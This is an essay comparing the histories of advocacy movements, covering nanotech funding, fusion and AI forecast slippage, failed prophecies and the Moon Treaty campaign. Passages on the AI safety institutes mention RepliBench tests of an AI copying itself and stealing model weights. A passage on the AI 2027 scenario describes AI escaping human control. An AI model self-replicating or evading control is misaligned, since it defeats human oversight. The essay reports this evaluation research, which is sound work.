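The first open call for proposals on atomically precise manufacturing came only in December 2016, from the Department of Energy. Zyvex Labs, which was hoping for a grant, welcomed it in *A Milestone for Funding of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2017) as the first American offer of money explicitly for this kind of manufacturing. InterNano, a nanomanufacturing website, pointed out that the department had already been inviting small businesses to propose such projects for several years. Zyvex gave much of the credit for the call to David Forrest, an official who had long argued for the field inside the department.

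### Why the proposal was left out

Some critics at the time thought that officials and companies were avoiding a frightening idea. The law professor Glenn Reynolds wrote that the business community found advanced nanotechnology "spooky" and feared that public discussion would get in the way of selling products. But the Act is evidence against a simple version of this explanation. It required a second study, on responsible development, whose subjects included self-replicating machines, their release into the environment and the use of nanotechnology in developing artificial intelligence. Congress would probably not have named these subjects in the law if it had wanted to avoid discussing them. Tinker also gave a commercial reason, a better return on investment, though a lobbyist worried about public fear might well have said the same thing.

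Another explanation is that chemists were protecting their field. Richard Smalley, the best-known opponent of the proposal, disputed in print that assemblers could work, but he was also one of the initiative's best-known supporters and had urged Congress in 1999 to fund nanotechnology. Reason magazine quotes a physicist who in 2006 called Drexler "the name that can't be spoken in polite society". That kind of stigma probably discouraged applicants and reviewers, but it doesn't explain the change to the Act very well, because the only people known to have lobbied for the change represented businesses. The National Research Council's scientists and engineers also examined molecular manufacturing when they could have ignored it.

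The committee's findings support the remaining possibility, that the proposal was not ready to fund. An agency can't easily spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a machine when nobody can say what the first experiments should be. This is the most convincing explanation for why Drexler's ideas received so little of the initiative's money in its early years. But it doesn't explain well why a feasibility study was cancelled, since such a study is meant to find out whether something is ready. It also doesn't explain the ten years between the committee's recommendation and the Department of Energy's open call. Lobbying probably accounts for the cancellation, and stigma for some of the delay.

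Losing the study may not have hurt the movement much, because the committee answered the question anyway and its answer did not lead to a large programme.

### What the wider definition paid for

Supporters of the official definition can point to a lot of useful science. Omar Yaghi shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for metal–organic frameworks, which are crystals of metal ions and organic molecules with so many pores that a few grams have the surface area of a football pitch. Companies sell some of them to capture carbon dioxide and collect water from air. The National Science and Technology Council lists three federal agencies among Yaghi's funders. The field also includes the fatty nanoparticles that carry the mRNA in mRNA vaccines.

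It is harder to say how much of this the initiative caused. Chemists made the first metal–organic frameworks in the late 1980s, before the initiative existed, and its agencies already funded chemistry. But it paid for shared laboratories and instruments, the kind of equipment that researchers who place single atoms also need. Spending the same money on assemblers in 2001 would probably have produced less.

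#### Atomically precise construction in 2026

Researchers can now make several kinds of very small structure with atomic precision. The Department of Energy's 2019 summary lists patterns of 10 by 10 atoms, made on silicon with the tip of a scanning microscope, and "molecular Lego" of about 1,000 atoms, which chemists assemble from rigid building blocks. A third method, DNA origami, folds strands of DNA into chosen shapes.

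Kaarsberg, who worked in the office that made the department's grants, described their results in a talk from about 2021, *AMO's Program in Atomically Precise Manufacturing and Nanocarbon Metals*. She said funding had peaked in 2018. A team in Texas was trying to make microscope tips work 100 to 1,000 times faster. Another team, in Los Angeles, had created a diamond-like tool to extract single atoms, which is close to what Drexler proposed, but the work fell behind after a Canadian banknote company bought the team's partner. Kaarsberg thought the company was probably at the centre of a $200 million Canadian programme, though little about it was public. She considered a project to make catalysts for polyester the most advanced.

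The Department of Energy justified these projects by the energy they might save, but the nearest-term customers were in electronics. In 2004 researchers in Australia used a microscope tip to put single phosphorus atoms at chosen places in a silicon crystal. By 2025 an Australian company, Silicon Quantum Computing, had used the technique to make a quantum processor with 11 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. The department has also given a small company about $200,000 to work on atomically precise qubits.

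Nobody is close to making ordinary products this way. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> atoms, so an arm that placed a million atoms a second would take about 1.6 billion years to assemble it. Drexler proposed using enormous numbers of machines at once, but nobody has built one yet. The path he suggested in 1981 began with designing proteins, and that step has gone well. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it, and his laboratory has designed proteins that fit together like an axle and a wheel. These proteins are still far from the tougher second-generation machines Drexler expected to follow.

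### The AI safety institutes change their names

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023, and each dropped the word "safety" from its institute's name in 2025. This differs from the pattern in nanotechnology, where government kept the popular word and used it for other work.

#### Britain

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced that Britain's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government said it would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change".

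That was largely true for the AI safety community's main concern, loss of control, which the institute's original plan had listed among the things it would test for. Two months after the renaming, the institute published RepliBench, which tests the skills an AI system would need to copy itself onto other computers and keep running, such as obtaining computing power and stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. In July 2025 the institute and its partners launched the Alignment Project, a research fund that started with £15 million. The institute has also kept studying some effects on society, such as how well AI can persuade people. The clearest loss was work on bias, which matters greatly to many critics of AI but was never the safety community's central worry.

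#### The United States

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that "censorship and regulations" had been imposed in the name of national security. The centre was to test for "demonstrable risks" in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also assess foreign AI systems and resist foreign regulation it considered burdensome to American companies.

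Much of the practical work stayed the same. The centre remained within the National Institute of Standards and Technology and continued to rely on voluntary agreements with AI companies. The old institute's published tests had also dealt mainly with biology, cyber attacks and software development. But Lutnick's announcement did not mention loss of control. One of the centre's first large reports, in September 2025, compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones on performance, security and censorship. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 did still call for research into controlling AI systems and understanding how they work, with the centre as a partner.

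#### How close the parallel is

The British case is almost the opposite of nanotechnology, since the government changed the name and kept most of the idea. It had also hired people from the community, including the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Drexler never had a comparable position in the nanotechnology initiative. The American case is closer to nanotechnology, because the stated remit moved away from loss of control and towards competition with China. But the government was not using the movement's popularity to sell something else, since "safety" had become an unpopular word in Washington by 2025 and keeping it would have brought little benefit.

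The broad use of the phrase "AI safety" is a better parallel. Companies and officials apply it to offensive answers, fraud and the protection of children as well as to loss of control. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others have sometimes used the joke term "AI notkilleveryoneism" for the narrower concern. Drexler's supporters had the same problem and tried "molecular nanotechnology", "zettatechnology" and "productive nanosystems" in turn. Unlike their work, the narrower kind of AI safety work gets public money, at least in Britain.

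A government can pay now for tests that look for signs that a current AI model might evade control, and it can publish the results. In 2000 nobody had a molecular assembler to examine. Ministers could still end the tests without renaming an institute again, by redirecting its staff and budget. The AI safety institutes also began without legal power to make a company submit a model or delay its release, so a government can keep paying for the tests and still do nothing about the results.

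## Predicted dates and how they moved

People who hear about a speculative technology usually ask when it will arrive. Advocates who need money or attention have a reason to name an early date, and anyone can check the prediction once the date passes.

The slip rate measures how many years a predicted date moves later for each calendar year that passes. If a forecaster predicts in year *t*<sub>1</sub> that the technology will arrive in year *D*<sub>1</sub>, and in year *t*<sub>2</sub> that it will arrive in year *D*<sub>2</sub>, the slip rate is (*D*<sub>2</sub> − *D*<sub>1</sub>)/(*t*<sub>2</sub> − *t*<sub>1</sub>). A project that is on schedule has a slip rate of 0. At 1, the goal stays the same number of years away, as in the old joke that fusion is always 30 years away. Above 1, the goal gets further away, and below 0, the predicted date moves earlier.

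A slip rate of 1 can be consistent with good forecasting. Suppose fusion depends on a breakthrough that has a 2.3% chance of happening in any given year, however long people have already waited. The chance of waiting more than another 30 years is then always about even, so an honest forecaster would say every year that fusion is 30 years away. This reasoning doesn't apply to engineers with a schedule. If they have completed ten years of a 30-year plan, they should have 20 left.

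### Fusion

Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, collected 45 texts from 1986 to 2022 with estimates of how many years away fusion was. They fitted a curve to the estimates for a first power plant and read off the number of years remaining for the present and for 10, 20 and 30 years earlier. Adding each number to its year gives the date people expected.

| Year | Years away | Expected date | Slip rate over the decade |
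|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 19.3 | 2012 | |
| 2003 | 28.3 | 2031 | 1.9 |
| 2013 | 27.8 | 2041 | 0.95 |
| 2023 | 17.8 | 2041 | 0 |

The expected date slipped by 19 years in the first decade, by about 10 in the second and not at all in the third. Takeda and colleagues conclude that the joke is wrong, "technically speaking", but only the last decade supports their optimism. Over the whole 30 years, their figures give an average slip of 0.95 years per year, almost the one year per year that the joke implies.

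The data are also poor. Only 23 of the estimates concern a first power plant, and only one of those was published before 2000, in a 1989 report that put fusion 10 or 20 years away. The figure for 1993, and therefore the 19-year slip, depends heavily on that report. About a dozen texts repeat the joke and make no forecast of their own. Takeda and colleagues count them anyway, arguing that a writer who quotes the joke chooses whether to say 30, 40 or 50 years. They even count a book that was meant to "dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away" as an estimate of 50 years.

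They also fitted straight lines, which show the predicted wait shrinking by 2.5 years per decade for a first plant and by 4.3 for a commercial one. Neither trend is statistically significant (*p* = 0.21 and 0.17). One sentence in the paper swaps the two slopes, but the next sentence and the table give them correctly. The curves are significant at the usual threshold, but the data used to fit them include the jokes.

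In May 2026, Takeda told Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?* that scientists now believe fusion is "only 17.8 years away", the same number as three years before. Taken literally, this means the predicted date moved back one year for each year that passed, a slip rate of 1. Takeda has an interest in the answer as a co-founder and the chief strategist of Kyoto Fusioneering, a fusion company.

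#### Forecasts with dates

Individual forecasts are easier to check. In February 1968, *Science News* reported that David Rose, a nuclear engineer at MIT, thought full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might need another 20 to 30 years to reach the grid. A start in 1973 would have meant power between 1993 and 2003. Temming's *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy* revisited this forecast in 2018. Optimistic estimates then put the first plants on the grid no sooner than 2040. The date had moved by 37 to 47 years in 50, a slip rate of 0.74 to 0.94 years per year.

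Temming also reported that ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, would switch on in 2025. Six years after that report, in 2024, its managers delayed the start of research by nine years to 2034, though they now plan to start with a more complete machine.

More cautious forecasters have done better. In 1989, a government committee chaired by the physicist John Holdren expected large-scale commercial fusion "probably 2030 and beyond". In the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024, updated 2026), Holdren says he would bet against a successful commercial reactor before 2050. If both dates are treated as forecasts, the predicted date moved 20 years in 37, a slip rate of 0.54. The 1989 forecast has not yet been proved wrong.

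Turchi (2022), in *Fusion power's future*, offers a harsher rule from 60 years in the field. When the programme was 10 years old, the reactor was said to be 10 years away, when it was 20 the reactor was 20 years away, and so on. This would be a slip rate of 2, but the rule is a recollection and doesn't fit Rose, who in 1968 expected to wait at least 25 years when the programme was less than 20 years old. Turchi also recalls that engineers used to tell the 30-year joke about electric rocket propulsion. Hundreds of spacecraft now use it, so a technology can still arrive after its predicted date has slipped for decades. Turchi thinks it helped that engineers could test electric thrusters often and quickly, whereas a useful fusion experiment may be too big and expensive for that.

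In 1980 Congress wrote into law a target of 2000 for a demonstration fusion plant. Fusion scientists often blame missed dates on a lack of funding. Carlos Romero Talamás, who runs a fusion company, told Gizmodo that the optimistic dates had assumed adequate and steady funding, which never came. This is a fair defence of anyone who stated that condition at the time, but a weaker one of the field, because forecasters who have seen funding fall short for decades should start to allow for it.

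### Colonies, assemblers and revival

Gerard O'Neill's 1974 article gave 1988 as the earliest date for the first space colony and 2008 for the full-size cylinders. Both dates assumed that funding would start almost at once and that the Space Shuttle would be cheap. Neither happened, and no space agency ever adopted a schedule for building a colony, so there is no later official date to show how fast the predictions slipped.

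Eric Drexler was vaguer. *Engines of Creation* argued that assemblers were coming but gave no year. When Senator Al Gore asked about timing at the 1992 hearing, Drexler said that 15 years would not be surprising for large-scale applications, which meant about 2007. Three years later he gave Wired magazine 2015 as the date for an assembler. The two answers concern different milestones, and the first was not a firm prediction, but both years passed without an assembler.

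O'Neill and Drexler had shown, at best, that physics allowed their machines. That is little help in predicting when anyone will build them, because the timing depends on money, rival technologies and problems nobody has encountered yet.

Cryonics organisations don't promise a date for revival, so they can't miss one. They don't need a date, because a patient in liquid nitrogen loses nothing by waiting another century if the storage holds. But without one, nobody can tell whether cryonics is on schedule, whereas the funders of a fusion programme that misses its date have a reason to ask what went wrong.

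### When a prophecy fails

The best-known theory of how believers react to a missed date comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They argued that failure can make belief stronger. People who have given up jobs or friends for a belief find it painful to admit that it was false, a discomfort that Festinger called cognitive dissonance. If other believers are around them, they can keep the belief and ease the discomfort by recruiting, since each convert makes the belief seem more plausible.

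Their evidence came from a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago housewife who said she received messages from extraterrestrials. Martin predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. The psychologists and their paid observers joined the group by posing as believers. When no saucer came, Martin announced that the group had spread so much light that the flood would not happen. According to the book, members who had avoided publicity then began to seek it.

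*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) disputes nearly all of this, using UFO magazines from the 1950s and Festinger's newly unsealed papers. The group was recruiting well before the date. *When Prophecy Fails* says that no editor who received the group's first announcement appeared to have published it, but Kelly found it in the September 1954 issue of one magazine. The researchers' own notes describe members working hard to convert five visiting teenagers.

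The researchers also influenced the result. Martin's followers treated Riecken as a spiritual authority, "Brother Henry". On the night the prophecy failed, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. Martin wrote the message about the cancelled flood only after he came back and declared that his doubts had gone. The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically, and Kelly found no defence of the prophecy in 24 later volumes of her teachings.

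Kelly is persuasive about what the group did because much of his evidence comes from the researchers themselves. His claim that they deliberately misled readers is harder to prove, though Festinger's two accounts do conflict. The 1956 book describes many doubters and several people who left, but a year later Festinger wrote of 25 to 30 people who had believed completely.

In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, objected that Martin and her closest followers became more committed to UFOs in general after the failure, and that flaws in one study do not refute the theory of cognitive dissonance. Both points seem right. The first suggests that people can give up a particular prediction when its date passes and still keep the wider belief. Similarly, O'Neill's followers gave up on a colony by 1988 but kept their enthusiasm for space.

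#### Do groups usually survive?

Melton argued in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (1985) that religious groups generally survive a failed prophecy. Kelly replies in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025) that scholars have mostly studied the survivors, since a group that falls apart leaves little to study. He finds that even among the published cases, the most common outcome is that the group ends. Groups fare better if they take their prophecy from a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, than if they rely on one person's revelations.

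Some groups keep setting dates after a prediction fails. Balch followed a Bahá'í sect whose leader set twenty dates for Armageddon or lesser disasters between 1980 and 1995. But an earlier study by Balch and others found that the sect's first failed prediction had reduced its size, conviction and enthusiasm, the opposite of what Festinger predicted.

A group can also become more extreme without anyone in it becoming more convinced. Suppose half the members are 90% sure of a belief and half are 50% sure, for an average of 70%. If a failed prediction drives out the doubters, the average rises to 90%. Eliezer Yudkowsky described this process in his essay "Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs". Commenters on *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a discussion on his old website LessWrong, pointed out that the essay uses Festinger's book as a source. The arithmetic does not depend on what happened in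 Chicago, but the essay has lost its best-known example.

None of the four older movements matches Festinger's theory well. The theory predicts more recruiting after a failed prediction, but L5 members became less active and the Foresight Institute changed its focus. The movements' dates were also estimates that became less believable over several years, rather than failing on a single night.

### Human-level AI

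Early forecasts of AI were as bad as those of fusion. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. The AI safety community also began with a forecast that proved wrong. Around 2001, when the Singularity Institute still hoped to build advanced AI itself, Yudkowsky expected its system to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

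#### Surveys of researchers

The largest surveys have asked AI researchers when there would be a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The slip rate, meaning the change in the predicted date per calendar year, was about −0.2 from 2016 to 2022 and −13 from 2022 to 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the last two surveys.

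Some predicted dates moved later. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a report on a 2019 survey, found that the combined date from some of the people who had also answered in 2016 had moved from 2062 to 2076. Of 18 narrower tasks in the 2016 survey, such as folding laundry, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys.

The answers also depend heavily on the wording. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the 50% date for machines that could do every occupation was 2116, nearly 70 years later than the date for every task, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Respondents expected to wait 17 years for machines that could do every task if they had to name a year for a given probability, but 34 years if they had to give a probability for a given year. Differences this large suggest that most researchers had no settled forecast in mind. The change between 2022 and 2023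 is better evidence than either date, because the questions stayed nearly the same and the dates for tasks and occupations both moved earlier.

#### Two forecasters who kept a record

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the forecaster Eli Lifland helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon escapes human control. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shows how Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates moved for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work. Kokotajlo's 2018 median is a rough reconstruction from a forecast he made about a different year. The last row applies the change of about a year and a half announced in April 2026 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026).

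| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's slip rate is about −5 from 2018 to April 2026, but 1.6 if the count starts in January 2025, so a critic and a supporter could each find an accurate figure to support their case. Before 2025, both forecasters moved their dates much earlier. They moved them later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026, so their dates have not receded steadily as fusion's did.

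The latest change had two causes. METR, a group that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. Kokotajlo had thought this length was doubling every five and a half months, and in April he changed his estimate to four. He also lowered the length of task he thought a fully automated programmer would need to handle, from three years of human work to one. He made this second change because a new model had impressed him, so it rested more on judgement than on measurement.

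In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported slightly earlier dates again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They tried three methods, based on METR's measurements, company revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers, and all three gave similar answers. They admit that they may have been unconsciously biased in choosing the inputs. They also made clear that their forecasts now assume progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. If a government does slow it down, missing the predicted dates will not prove the forecasts wrong.

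They estimate that events have moved at 70 to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, which is a small error by the standards of fusion. Kokotajlo had also published a year-by-year forecast in 2021 that ran to 2026, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years that followed. The blog's author helped write *AI 2027*, so this isn't an independent verdict.

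#### How wide the disagreement is

Other forecasters who have seen the same progress expect to wait much longer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from April and May 2026 in which respondents predicted when most of the panel would agree that AI could outperform a strong professional at nearly all the non-physical work in every such occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, an even chance that it would be by 2050. Together these imply about a 40% chance by 2050. The middle half of the experts' range ran from 2039 to 2065. The superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, gave 2047.

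The panel expected slower progress in the near term than occurred. On 20 April 2026 the best model could complete software tasks of about an hour and a half with 80% reliability. The median expert expected the task length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed. This miss is a reason to expect the panel's dates to move earlier, although an error about the next few months doesn't mean its forecasts for 2050 are wrong.

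*Situational Awareness*, a 2026 scorecard on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists forecasts by well-known people in AI. Elon Musk expected human-level AI by the end of 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave it about a 50% chance by 2030, and the researcher Andrej Karpathy thought it was about a decade away. In February the forecast on the website Metaculus was a 50% chance by 2033. Anthropic has predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicts that this will clearly have proved wrong by mid-2027.

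The forecasts differ partly because these forecasters do not all define human-level AI the same way, and partly because they interpret scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, differently. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to expect faster gains on benchmarks. But someone can expect fast gains and still expect a long wait for human-level AI if they think benchmarks leave out much of what makes a worker useful. The same article describes disagreement on this point as a crucial difference between Lifland and the AI company Mechanize. More benchmark results will not settle that disagreement, but a record of how much paid work AI does might.

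### The cost of an early date

In January 2026, newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had changed his mind. The Irish Examiner's headline was *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Lifland and colleagues complained that several papers had compared the year they had previously thought most likely, 2027, with a new figure that was closer to a median. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the most likely year comes well before the median. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

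The complaint is justified, but the forecasters had put the year in their title, and most readers will remember 2027 rather than the probability distribution. If 2027 ends without the events in the scenario, people who never read the details will have a reason to ignore the next warning, even if it comes with better evidence. The damage looks limited so far. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo runs, reports that he testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026, eight months after those headlines.

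A community that believes its own early prediction may also plan badly. Someone who expects human-level AI in three years has little reason to start a five-year doctorate, and a donor with the same view will prefer a quick campaign to an institute that needs a decade to become useful. If the date then slips by ten years, the community will be short of the senior researchers and institutions it could have built. Holdren describes a similar danger in fusion, where investors who expect early returns could commit the field to dead-end designs and so delay success.

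A date that is too late can be worse, because governments may have no time left to prepare. This is the usual argument for warning early, and a good one, but people can warn early without claiming that the early date is likely. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027. Governments can prepare for a 10% chance, and the forecast won't be proved wrong if 2027 passes without such machines.

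## Blocking a treaty, passing a law and winning a budget

A movement that wants something from a government can try to stop a measure, get one enacted or get one funded. Stopping one is usually easiest. A bill in the US Congress has to get through committee, both houses and the president, and its opponents need to win at only one of these stages. If a bill has a 70% chance at each of five stages, it has only a 17% chance of becoming law. A programme then needs money every year. If it has a 90% chance of escaping cuts in any one year, it has slightly less than an even chance of escaping them for seven years in a row. Real votes aren't independent, since a popular bill tends to do well at every stage, but opponents still have the advantage.

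Congress also uses separate laws to permit programmes and to fund them. An authorisation permits or directs a programme, and an appropriation gives it money. Different committees write them, so advocates can persuade one committee and fail to persuade the other.

### Proving that a movement caused a result

In 1995 Shell dropped its plan for disposing of the Brent Spar, a disused North Sea oil installation, after Greenpeace called for a boycott and sales fell. *Was It Worth the Effort?* (Giugni, 1998), a review of research on what social movements achieve, points out that even in this apparently clear victory for a movement, somebody else, such as a politician, might have persuaded Shell to drop the plan.

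Giugni borrows a framework from the sociologist Charles Tilly that compares what a movement demanded, what its actions caused and what outside events caused. A movement that gets what it demanded may have caused the result alone, caused it jointly with outside events, or had no effect. Its members will usually prefer to believe that they caused it.

Researchers also disagree about how much a movement's own choices matter. William Gamson studied 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945, and found that centralised groups with a single demand succeeded more often. Jack Goldstone reanalysed the same data and found that organisation and tactics made no difference. He argued that groups won when the whole country was in crisis. To judge how much a movement contributed to a particular victory, it helps to ask who else wanted it and whether the same thing happened where the movement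 had no influence.

### The Moon Treaty

In July 1979 a United Nations committee finished a treaty on the Moon and other bodies in the solar system. Article XI called the Moon and its resources "the common heritage of mankind". No country, company or person could own minerals still in the ground. When mining was about to become feasible, the parties would set up an "international regime" to govern it. They would share the benefits fairly, with special consideration for developing countries and for countries that had contributed to exploration. Under Article IV, exploration and use of the Moon should benefit all countries, whatever their level of development.

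Eric Drexler and other members of the L5 Society saw the treaty as a threat to their plans, because Gerard O'Neill's colony depended on material from the Moon. According to Michaud, the society knew it had neither the contacts nor the skill to stop a treaty. Carolyn Henson phoned Leigh Ratiner, a Washington lawyer, who told her fighting it would cost about $100,000. L5's board was divided. Jerry Pournelle reportedly thought the cause was lost, and one board member, an international lawyer, supported the treaty. The board voted to fight, and the campaign cost less than Ratiner had estimated.

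Ratiner had been the main American negotiator on deep-sea minerals for four years and was already lobbying against parts of the Law of the Sea, another UN treaty, which applied the phrase "common heritage" to minerals on the ocean floor. Ratiner (1979), in *Moon Treaty Attacked in Testimony to House*, told a congressional subcommittee that Article XI was almost identical to a 1970 UN declaration about the seabed. Diplomats had since turned that declaration into detailed draft rules. These would limit how much anyone could mine and put all seabed mining under an international authority, controlled by an assembly in which every country had one vote. Ratiner argued that most governments would expect the same arrangement for the Moon.

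The State Department replied that the treaty did not forbid mining and that negotiators could give "common heritage" a different meaning in space. "You'll still be able to make a buck off the moon," one official said in Time's *Moon treaty stirs a storm*. The department was right about the text, which left the rules for mining to a later conference. But Ratiner had a good point that investors would have had to spend large sums before they knew those rules.

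Ratiner and L5 volunteers, including Drexler and Christine Peterson, briefed congressional staff. Ratiner also drafted a letter for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. In November 1979 the committee's two senior members, Frank Church and Jacob Javits, sent the secretary of state a letter urging him not to sign the treaty. The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty in December, with American support, but the State Department suspended plans to sign it and President Jimmy Carter ordered a review.

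A Senate subcommittee held hearings on the treaty in July 1980. The State Department's legal adviser conceded that the United States would not sign that year. NASA's administrator described his attitude to the treaty as "massive indifference" and thought lunar mining was feasible but far too expensive. A witness from the American Mining Congress, a trade association, warned that the treaty would discourage investment, as the seabed negotiations had. Ratiner suggested refusing to sign until the UN agreed on a definition of "common heritage" that protected American interests. When a senator asked whether the State Department could negotiate a good definition, Ratiner said no.

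Ratiner's own office wrote L5 News' *Moon Treaty Hearings* (1980), which describes these exchanges and gives L5 all the credit for the delay in signing. The review never produced a report, and officials considered the treaty dead after Ronald Reagan's election, according to a trade-magazine article that L5 News reprinted as *UN Moon Treaty Falling to US Opposition Groups* (1982).

#### Whether the treaty would have failed anyway

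In a January 1980 advertisement in L5 News, the campaign claimed that the Carter administration had been ready to sign the treaty and would have done so without the campaign's efforts. Some independent evidence supports this. Time described L5 as leading the critics and said that aerospace companies and members of Congress had echoed its doubts. The State Department also changed course soon after the senators sent their letter.

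But the treaty had powerful opponents who cared little about space colonies, and the space writer Thomas Heppenheimer called L5 "the tail on a very large dog". Michaud concludes that members of Congress, and Ratiner himself, opposed the treaty mainly to protect seabed mining, and that it had little support outside a small circle of international lawyers and academics. Ratiner found L5 useful because he could say that he represented citizens acting on principle rather than companies protecting their interests.

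Later events also suggest that the treaty would have failed even without L5's opposition. Ratification needs two-thirds of the Senate, and by March 1980 five members of the Foreign Relations Committee, from both parties, had serious reservations, according to L5 News' *Moon Treaty Update* (1980). In 1982 Reagan refused to sign the Law of the Sea treaty, which L5 had not campaigned against. The Soviet Union, where L5 had no influence, never signed the Moon Treaty either. Fewer than twenty countries belong to the Moon Treaty today, and none of them has launched its own astronauts. L5 probably prevented an American signature in 1979 or 1980, but the Senate was unlikely to ratify the treaty anyway.

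L5 could not repeat its success when it lobbied for money. In January 1980 Carter's budget left out $5.5 million for further studies of solar power satellites, which O'Neill's followers hoped would pay for a colony. L5 again used Ratiner as its lobbyist, and organised 500 to 700 volunteers, many of them from the treaty campaign, to phone others who would then call or write to Washington. The authorising committees in both houses agreed to the studies, but a House appropriations subcommittee refused the money. The main difference from the treaty campaign was that mining companies had wanted the treaty stopped, while few powerful interests wanted the satellites built.

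### The fusion act of 1980

Fusion had much stronger support in Congress that year. In January Mike McCormack, a Democratic congressman from Washington state, introduced a bill to speed up research on magnetic fusion. The House passed it in August by 365 votes to 7. The Christian Science Monitor's *Hydrogen fusion* reported that the bill would authorise $20 billion over two decades. The bill called for an engineering test facility by 1987 and a demonstration power plant by the end of the century.

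The Energy Department objected that this was unrealistic. It had planned to decide on a test facility only after scientists ignited a fusion fuel in the laboratory, and it expected a demonstration plant some time after 2000, if one proved possible. The department asked a panel under Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Laboratories to review the pace. The panel agreed that the programme was ready for an engineering machine but proposed a more modest one. According to Physics Today's *Congress authorizes faster magnetic-fusion program*, the final Act was a compromise with a Senate bill. It moved the date of the test machine to 1990, which the department considered reasonable, and kept the goal of a demonstration plant around 2000.

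It is harder to say who persuaded Congress. *Prospects for practical fusion power*, a conference paper from the time, mentions another favourable panel, which advised a House committee. Its chairman, Robert Hirsch of Exxon, had earlier run the government's fusion programme. In a text hosted by Policy Commons, the Fusion Energy Foundation, the LaRouche group that the government later shut down, congratulated McCormack on behalf of its 10,000 members. The foundation may have produced some letters, but the petrol queues of 1979 better explain the 365 votes.

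#### What the Act promised and what Congress paid

Dean calls the *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980* a "$20 billion, 20-year" effort, but the final text contains no such sum. In the Act, the U.S. Congress declared that a lack of money, not technical barriers, was holding fusion back, and found that faster progress would require budget increases of 25% in each of the next two years and a doubling within seven. But the section on funding covered only one year and referred to another law for the amount, so every later increase would need a new vote.

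Carter signed the Act on 7 October 1980, calling it "a reasonable approach" (Carter 1980, *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980 Statement on Signing H.R. 6308*). Four weeks later he lost the presidency and McCormack lost his seat.

*Status Of DOE's Implementation Of The Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act* (1983), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that the programme had received less money than the Act implied. It got $451 million rather than $493 million for 1982 (8% less) and $466 million rather than $616 million for 1983 (24% less). The Energy Department no longer planned to build the 1990 test machine or the demonstration plant. It hoped instead to build one machine of intermediate size and leave the rest to industry. A management plan that the Act required by January 1982 had still not reached Congress.

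The annual budget was supposed to reach $788 million by 1988, but in the late 1980s it was about $360 million. One large experiment in California, which used magnetic "mirrors" at the ends of a long tube, cost nearly $400 million to build. The department cancelled it as soon as it was finished because there was no money to run it.

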